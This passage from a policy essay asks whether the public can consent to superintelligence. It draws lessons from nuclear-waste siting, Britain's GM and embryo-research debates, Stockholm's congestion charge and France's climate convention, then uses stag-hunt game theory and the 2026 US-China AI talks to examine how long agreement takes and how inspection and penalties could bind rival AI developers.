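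Canadian courts have not provided one either. In a 2026 case about a different waste site, described in Torys' *Kebaowek* (2026), an appeal court ruled that the nuclear regulator didn't have to apply the declaration when judging whether the government had properly consulted Indigenous peoples. The Supreme Court is due to consider a related case in 2027.

The federal government now wants to declare the repository a project of national interest. Opponents quoted in Wawa-news' *Federal Government in Disarray Over Nuclear Waste Project Assessment* (2026) complain that the review would then consider how the project should go ahead, rather than whether it should. Fort Frances Times' *Full vetting on waste plan urged* reports that the public has until 15 January to comment. If ministers guarantee approval before the safety review is complete, the yes votes will have been treated as approval of the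 project, which Wabigoon Lake's voters, at least, were told they were not giving.

### Yucca Mountain

The United States nearly adopted consent-based siting first. In February 1980 President Jimmy Carter accepted a policy of "consultation and concurrence", under which a state would have to agree to each step before the next began, according to an American Nuclear Society article. In 1982 Congress passed a weaker law that let a state object to a repository but allowed a majority in both chambers to overrule the objection.

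That law also required officials to compare several sites. In 1987 Congress dropped the comparison and directed them to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state's governor formally objected in 2002, and Congress overruled him within months. But Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Congress, and the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. The repository was supposed to open in 1998. The country still needs a permanent site for more than 95,000 tonnes of nuclear waste, according to AP's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026).

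The Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository probably failed partly because nobody properly sought Nevada's consent. But unlike Eurajoki in Finland and Östhammar in Sweden, Nevada had no nuclear power plants, and it had bitter memories of nuclear weapons tests. Its senator Harry Reid, who became majority leader, was also unusually well placed to cut off the project's funding. Leaders of Nye County, where the mountain stands, have often supported the repository. If consent had been up to the county, as it was up to a municipality in Sweden, Yucca Mountain might count as a success.

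A repository for defence waste opened in New Mexico in 1999. *Transportation Institutional Issues* credits the opening to a process based on consent from the beginning, and cites a federal commission's view that local support helped ease the state's concerns. Opening the site still took decades and several legal battles.

The federal government is now looking for volunteers to host nuclear waste. In July 2026 five states signed non-binding agreements to consider hosting it along with new nuclear industry, and by December three were drafting host agreements. Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) quotes an Idaho official as saying that none is final. Congress would also have to change the law, because Yucca Mountain is still the only site it has designated, as KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026)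 points out. So far mainly governors have agreed, and nobody yet knows whether the towns will.

### Britain's GM debate hardened opposition

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops. A board at arm's length from ministers organised it. People held more than 600 meetings and sent in nearly 37,000 questionnaires, and over half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

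The organisers knew that many campaigners would take part, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been active in the debate. They met in small groups, spent two weeks learning more about the subject, and met again. They became more willing to believe that GM technology could help medicine and poorer countries, but also more convinced that nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health. The official report concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject.

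It is less clear how far this was true of the wider public. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, found in a national survey that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about 40% were neither for nor against. The unease was real, but the questionnaires made opposition look much more intense than it was. The 77 recruits are better evidence that learning about GM made people warier, but they were few and had no comparison group.

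Attitudes may also have hardened for good reason. In 1996, after years of assurances that British beef was safe, ministers had admitted that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Someone who remembered that could reasonably grow more suspicious on hearing that scientists hadn't studied GM food's long-term effects.

Participants in the debate had no power to refuse anything. In March 2004 the British government agreed in principle to one variety of GM maize, subject to conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials suggested that the weedkillers used with them harmed wildlife. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Shoppers arguably had more influence than the debate, because supermarkets had already taken GM ingredients out of their own-brand food. Twenty years later, British farmers still grew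 no GM crops commercially.

### From the Warnock report to licensed clinics

The British government handled embryo research differently. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, it asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of 16 people, including doctors, lawyers and a theologian. The committee took evidence from the public, but its members were appointed and nobody could veto what they recommended.

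The Warnock committee's 1984 report proposed allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a licensing authority created by law. The limit falls shortly before an embryo begins to form the structure that becomes its spine. Warnock also wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days, because one based on something like whether an embryo could feel pain would have left researchers and inspectors arguing over every case. Three members of the committee dissented because they opposed any such research.

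In February 1985 British MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have outlawed research on human embryos, but the bill later ran out of time. The government then waited while scientists set up a voluntary licensing body and, with patients' groups, spent several years explaining how the research could help people with infertility and inherited diseases. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow it. The resulting law also let medical staff refuse to take part on grounds of conscience.

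The arrangement later worked for a more radical technique, mitochondrial donation, which prevents a mother from passing on diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The technique uses a donor's egg, so the child inherits a small amount of DNA from a third person. In 2012 the licensing authority held workshops, open meetings and a representative survey, and reported general support. People who chose to answer open consultations were more hostile, and about six in ten of the roughly 1,850 responses to the government's draft rules in 2014 opposed them. MPs approved the rules anyway in February 2015, by 382 to 128. The authority then licensed a clinic in Newcastle and approved patients one by one, and in 2025 doctors there reported the births of eight babies.

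Someone who thinks an embryo is a person would say that Parliament authorised killing, and no consultation has changed that view. But the long argument did produce a clear rule, with an enforcer, that most people could tolerate. It's hard to say how much of this came from involving the public, because the technique also offered children to couples who badly wanted them, doctors were widely trusted, and people who objected didn't have to use it.

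### Stockholm tried the charge before voting

Stockholm's mayor promised before the 2002 election not to introduce a congestion charge, then accepted one because the Green Party demanded it in return for supporting the national government. In autumn 2005, only about 36% of residents said they would vote for the charge.

Stockholm's congestion charge trial ran from January to July 2006. Drivers paid up to 60 kronor a day (about $8 at the time) to cross into or out of the inner city, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. By May, roughly half of residents supported the charge. In the September referendum, it won about 53% of the valid votes in the city, not counting blank ballots. A new national government made the charge permanent in 2007. Support was around 65% by the end of that year and later passed 70%.

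People in many of the surrounding municipalities, who also drove into the city, voted in separate ballots, and about 60% said no. The government kept the charge but promised to spend the money on roads.

Residents had little say before the trial, so involvement can't explain why support rose during it. Experience of the charge is the more likely reason. Support was much lower elsewhere when voters had to decide without a trial. About 74% rejected a charge in Edinburgh in 2005, and 79% did in Greater Manchester in 2008.

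Visible improvements in traffic may not fully explain why support for congestion charges rises after they are introduced. Support also rose in Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, after it introduced a charge in 2013, even though it had less congestion to relieve. Maria Börjesson and her colleagues (2016) attribute the shift mainly to people's preference for existing arrangements. Support still fell short of a majority in a 2014 advisory referendum, in which 57% voted against the charge, but the council kept it.

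### France's convention and the promise of "no filter"

In November 2018 the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) began blocking French roads to protest against a rise in fuel taxes. The government cancelled the rise. President Emmanuel Macron then convened a citizens' assembly, the Citizens' Convention on Climate, to propose ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". He promised not to filter its proposals before submitting them to Parliament or a referendum, or enacting them directly as regulations.

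After nine months, the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate presented 149 proposals. In polls, most French people supported most of the main ones, though not a lower speed limit on motorways. President Macron immediately rejected three, including that speed limit. Ministers and legislators rejected or weakened most of the rest. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A proposed referendum on putting climate protection in the constitution was never held, because the two chambers of Parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

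When members met again in early 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Elected politicians were entitled to disagree with the convention's 150 unelected members, and Macron was wrong to promise otherwise. The convention also largely avoided the original dispute, because its members chose not to propose a higher carbon tax. The tax stayed at its 2018 rate for years afterwards.

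### Was it the engagement?

Towns that accepted nuclear waste had been consulted, but they had usually been offered money as well. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Back-End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* notes that developers in Finland and Sweden used economic benefits as a selling point. About eight months before Eurajoki's council voted, Posiva agreed to lease a mansion from the municipality and lend it money. In Canada, Ignace negotiated about C$170 million and South Bruce about C$418 million. The vote was narrower in South Bruce despite the larger offer, but South Bruce has five times as many people, so Ignace would have received roughly twice as much per resident.

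Money can also backfire. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village near a proposed nuclear waste repository, whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the researchers added an offer of compensation. Some people who would accept the repository as a civic duty apparently didn't want to look as if they had sold their agreement. Sweden's SKB made its money look less like a bribe by promising most of it to the community that wasn't chosen. Östhammar and its rival, Oskarshamn, would share up to 2 billion kronor in development projects, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository.

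Prior experience seems to have mattered more than the procedure. Storuman and Malå, which had no nuclear industry, invited SKB in but were free to refuse, and did. Östhammar had lived with reactors since 1980, and Sjoberg (2024) lists the power plant and SKB among its largest private employers. Jalonen (2014) attributes Eurajoki's agreement partly to how well the existing plant had served residents. Kari, Kojo and Litmanen (2010), in *Community divided*, discuss a less flattering explanation, the "nuclear oasis", in which a small, remote place accepts waste because it depends heavily on the industry. Such a town can legally refuse but may find it very hard to do so. A local nuclear industry isn't essential, though, since Ignace agreed without having a reactor.

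The effects of trust are just as hard to separate from those of engagement. People trusted British fertility doctors before any consultation on mitochondrial donation, but they distrusted ministers on food before *GM Nation?* began. If the government had set up a committee like Warnock's for GM crops, it might also have failed because people were suspicious of official advice.

These cases can't show what would have happened without public involvement, but they suggest that a right to refuse changes how developers behave. SKB had to leave Malå and find a community that would accept the repository, whereas Congress could overrule Nevada and had much less reason to persuade it. Governments can also take this right away. Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden, which includes Wolfenschiessen, blocked the repository in 1995 and again in 2002. The national parliament then abolished the cantons'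 veto, and Swiss communities now have only a consultative role, as Third Way's *Back end to innovation* describes.

### Nobody can send superintelligence to another town

A repository's dangers fall mostly on the people near it and along the route. Consent-based siting succeeds partly because only one town has to agree, so the developer can keep asking until one does. If 20 towns each have an independent 20% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one will accept is almost 99%. If the project would endanger all 20 towns and needed every one of them to agree, the chance would be about one in 100 trillion. Superintelligence would affect everyone, so consent from one place wouldn't be enough.

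If AI companies borrowed the siting model carelessly, it could make things worse. A company could look for the country most willing to host a superintelligence project, perhaps a poor one that needed the investment, and announce that it had the community's consent. Everyone else would be in the position of the Anishinabek Nation, exposed to a risk because other people had accepted it. No payment to the host would make up for a catastrophe elsewhere.

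The model suits data centres, whose noise, water use and demand for electricity are largely local. A town could get money to hire its own engineers, negotiate terms and withdraw before signing. But its agreement would cover only the building, not the AI systems a company trained there.

Stockholm's method could be applied to a ban on superintelligence but not to superintelligence itself, because that trial might be impossible to end. If a ban expired after two years unless voters renewed it, they could see what they had lost and gained before deciding. Even then, experience would be a poor guide. Stockholm's residents could see that the streets were emptier, but people living under a ban would notice the delayed medicines and couldn't see a disaster that didn't happen.

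## Can agreement come in time and bind those who refuse?

A public decision on superintelligence would be useless if it came after someone had built one, or if a determined government could ignore the decision. The two problems are connected because the most effective way to gain time is to slow development, which works only if nobody important refuses.

### How long does agreement take?

Nobody knows how much time there is. Amodei's June 2026 forecast points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The economists' July statement, which Landemore quotes, warns only that AI may become radically more powerful within a decade. A three-year procedure would be too slow if Amodei is right, but it could be fast enough on the economists' timeline.

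| Procedure | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Global Citizens' Assembly on food and climate, 2026 | Seven weeks of meetings |
| Ireland's abortion referendum, 2018 | About 18 months from the assembly's first session on abortion to the vote |
| France's climate convention | Nearly two years from the first meeting to the 2021 law |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Several years of negotiation, then 20 months from signing to entry into force |
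| Canada's nuclear waste site | 14 years from Ignace's offer to the choice of site |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Open for signature since 1996 and still not in force |

Most of this time is spent recruiting members, drafting laws, campaigning and ratifying, so software that speeds up deliberation would save only weeks. If a country started in January 2027 and followed Ireland's timetable, it would vote in mid-2028, at the far end of Amodei's forecast, and the result would bind only that country.

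Treaties are slower still because each government can hold out. The test-ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but never ratified it. Britain is trying something quicker. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt an AI "pact" at its Manchester summit in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico analysis. Few people know what the pact would contain. One official described the approach as a "coalition of the willing". Countries supporting Ukraine also use that term, and they have spent almost two years on a security plan they still haven't put into effect.

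### Rules that start before the public decides

A government could act first and ask the public soon afterwards. Italy's constitution similarly lets the government issue an emergency decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament turns it into law within 60 days. For AI, a government might ban very large training runs for 12 months, convene an assembly in the first month and hold a referendum in the eleventh. If voters rejected the ban, it would end.

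Companies would have a reason to delay the referendum with lawsuits if the ban lapsed without a vote, and the ban's supporters would have a reason to delay it if the ban stayed in force. The law should therefore fix the date of the vote. It should also forbid the government to reissue a lapsed ban. Italian governments kept reissuing lapsed decrees until the country's Constitutional Court stopped them in 1996. Like Stockholm's trial, though, this method suits a ban but not superintelligence itself.

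Landemore's plan applies the same idea to principles instead of laws, since slower assemblies could replace the first draft from her chatbot consultation. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, so companies could put one question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week. She admits that many people would be left out, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. In the United States, that took 132 years, from ratification in 1788 to the amendment that gave women the vote in 1920. The correction was possible because the constitution allowed people to change it, and a superintelligence whose makers had followed a bad first draft might not allow people to correct it.

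Under Frazier's proposal, a council of 100 citizens would choose model constitutions, and its choice would stand for two years. The federal centre that tests AI models could reconvene the council sooner if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Members would still need a three-month briefing before they started.

An assembly can set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, as *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* also suggests. This is the best answer to the objection that agreement takes too long, if people can foresee the emergency. It helps less with surprises, when officials would have to stretch the old limits or ignore them.

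### Slowing down to make time

Suppose superintelligence is 24 months away at the present pace, and governments take six months to agree on a slowdown, after which every developer works at half speed. The remaining 18 months of work then take 36, so superintelligence arrives after 42 months. The public gains 18 months, about as long as Ireland took to decide on abortion.

If the leading company slows down alone and its closest rival is four months behind, the public gains at most four months, however sincere the company is. Whether developers and governments would slow down together depends on what each wants and what each expects the others to do.

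### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

In their September essay, Landemore and Tang argue that the race is a "stag hunt", a game theory scenario based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare.

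The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare for the lead that a company or country can get by racing. Landemore and Tang see two such hunts, one inside the other. American companies fear each other, and so do the American and Chinese governments. The main argument against binding rules in the United States is "If we slow down, China wins," so ending the international race would also remove American companies' best excuse for resisting those rules.

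To test the argument with numbers, suppose each player assigns a value of 4 to joint restraint, 3 to racing, and 0 to holding back while another player races.

| | Everyone else holds back | Somebody else races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that all the others hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 75%.

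With one rival, 75% confidence is enough. With nine rivals who decide independently, a player needs all nine to hold back. If each is reliable with probability *r*, the condition is

$$r^9 > 0.75, \quad \text{so} \quad r > 0.75^{1/9} \approx 0.97$$

If nine rivals are each 90% reliable, all nine would hold back only 39% of the time, so even a player who would much rather cooperate would still race. Less reliability is needed if the agreement can survive one rival cheating. If restraint still had a payoff of 4 when one of the nine raced, 90% reliability would be enough.

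The value of racing matters as much as trust. A player who believed that the race would probably end in disaster might value it at 1 instead of 3. Restraint would then be the better choice if *p* were above 25%, and each of nine rivals would need to be only about 86% reliable. Good evidence of danger could therefore reduce the trust needed, if every player believed it.

Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, the other game that people often compare to the AI race. The table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if one number changes, so that racing while everyone else holds back is worth 5. Racing is then better whatever the others do, because 5 is more than 4 and 3 is more than 0, and even a player who was certain that everyone else would stop would race.

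### Inspectors and a trusted witness

If the race is a stag hunt, each player needs assurance that the others are keeping their word. Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems, and those evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies would hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which would hardly reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government.

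Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, but they could question the inspectors, hear from anyone the inspectors accused, and announce who had kept to the agreement.

Suppose a Chinese official thinks each of nine rivals has an 80% chance of holding back. Inspectors catch 90% of cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of honest rivals. Of every 100 such rivals, 78 would get a clean report, of whom 76 would be honest and two would be cheats. A rival with a clean report is therefore about 97% likely to be honest, which is just enough for the official to prefer restraint. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the figure would be 88%, which is too low. If he thought the inspectors worked for the Americans, he would learn nothing from a clean report,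 and his estimate would stay at 80%.

False alarms could also break the agreement. Even if all nine rivals were honest, inspectors would have a 37% chance of wrongly accusing at least one of them, and the others might start racing in response. A panel that heard the accused before anyone retaliated could prevent some of these breakdowns, and this may be the best use for the assembly.

It is less clear why the panel should consist of ordinary citizens. Scientists from countries without frontier companies would understand the evidence better. A lottery prevents the American and Chinese governments from picking the members, but not from pressuring their own citizens. If seats were allocated by population, China would have over four times as many as the United States, and an American official might not trust the result. Leaving out citizens of both countries would help, but the panel would then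 no longer represent humanity.

The idea of using an assembly to counter national rivalry predates this essay. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that one would bring missing public voices into the debate. But no global assembly has yet tried to judge whether a government was telling the truth about a secret project.

### What if a player would rather race?

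Landemore and Tang assume that nobody prefers the hare, and their argument fails for any player who does. Officials' public statements are compatible with either preference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone who preferred the stag but feared that the other side wouldn't cooperate might say this, as might someone who simply wanted to win.

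President Trump's position is harder to explain by fear alone. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". His administration calls AI in general "SI", for super intelligence. He didn't say he would change his mind if China stopped. But the next day he announced that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails", so it isn't certain that he prefers a race to a shared limit.

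If some players do prefer racing, others have to deter them with penalties. A player who values winning at 5 and joint restraint at 4 will stop only if the expected penalty for racing is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty itself has to be greater than 2, and if they catch one in ten, it has to be greater than 10. Better inspection therefore allows milder penalties, but some penalty is still necessary.

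Even Landemore, who prefers assurance to coercion, would put some pressure on refusers. Her August plan would exclude them from joint safety research and from favourable supplies of chips and computing power. Frazier would apply pressure through federal contracts, but a company could give those up, and they would do little to influence a Chinese company.

Access to chips is the strongest lever, and the United States already uses it to stay ahead. In November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. Trump conceded that if American companies don't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The restrictions will therefore become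 less effective as Chinese chips improve.

It is even harder to see who would coerce the United States. American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, which gives these smaller countries some leverage. But both also rely on American military protection, so using that leverage would be a great risk.

Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. Under international law, a treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't joined it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. The treaty probably still made the world safer by preventing many other countries from getting them, but with superintelligence, one refuser might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

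Coercing a refuser imposes a rule on people who rejected it. That can be a smaller imposition than letting the refuser endanger people who never accepted the risk, but it won't reassure anyone who fears a global authority more than the technology.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The U.S. and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have announced no limit on how capable AI may become. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Days later, both announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are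 nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", so the dialogue covers AI in general despite its American name.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

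VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they still have to decide what counts as a major military action. Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer, since he did not say what they would contain or give a timetable. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

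These steps could make a stag hunt a little easier. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by mistake, a call through the incident channel might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. Shared testing methods would also give inspectors something to check. But neither side has given up anything yet, so neither has learned whether the other would keep a promise that required a sacrifice.

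### Governments can agree without their people

A government can commit its country to a treaty that most citizens oppose, or refuse a limit that most of them want. The United States may be refusing such a limit now. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Many of the 63% might settle for strict standards instead, but Trump opposes anything that would "control" AI, which is far from either position. Americans did elect him, though, and they can later elect someone with different views on AI.

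China's government sounds more willing to accept limits, but it is much harder to find out what its people want. Xi has called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred national rules to international ones, which doesn't suggest demand for a pact. Chinese citizens can't vote Xi out or safely campaign against a national AI project. Deliberation exists there on a small scale. In 2005, officials in the township of Zeguo let randomly chosen residents rank local building projects and largely followed the ranking, but no such assembly has had power over national policy.

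A pact between Trump and Xi would have the consent of two governments, whose countries contain about a fifth of the world's people, but it would not show that either public had agreed. It could still be worth having as an interim measure, because two governments can act in months and could hold back development while slower procedures caught up.

But such a pact might not last long. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump's term ends in January 2029. A successor could drop a private understanding on the first day, but would find it harder to abandon a limit that Congress had passed or that voters had demanded.
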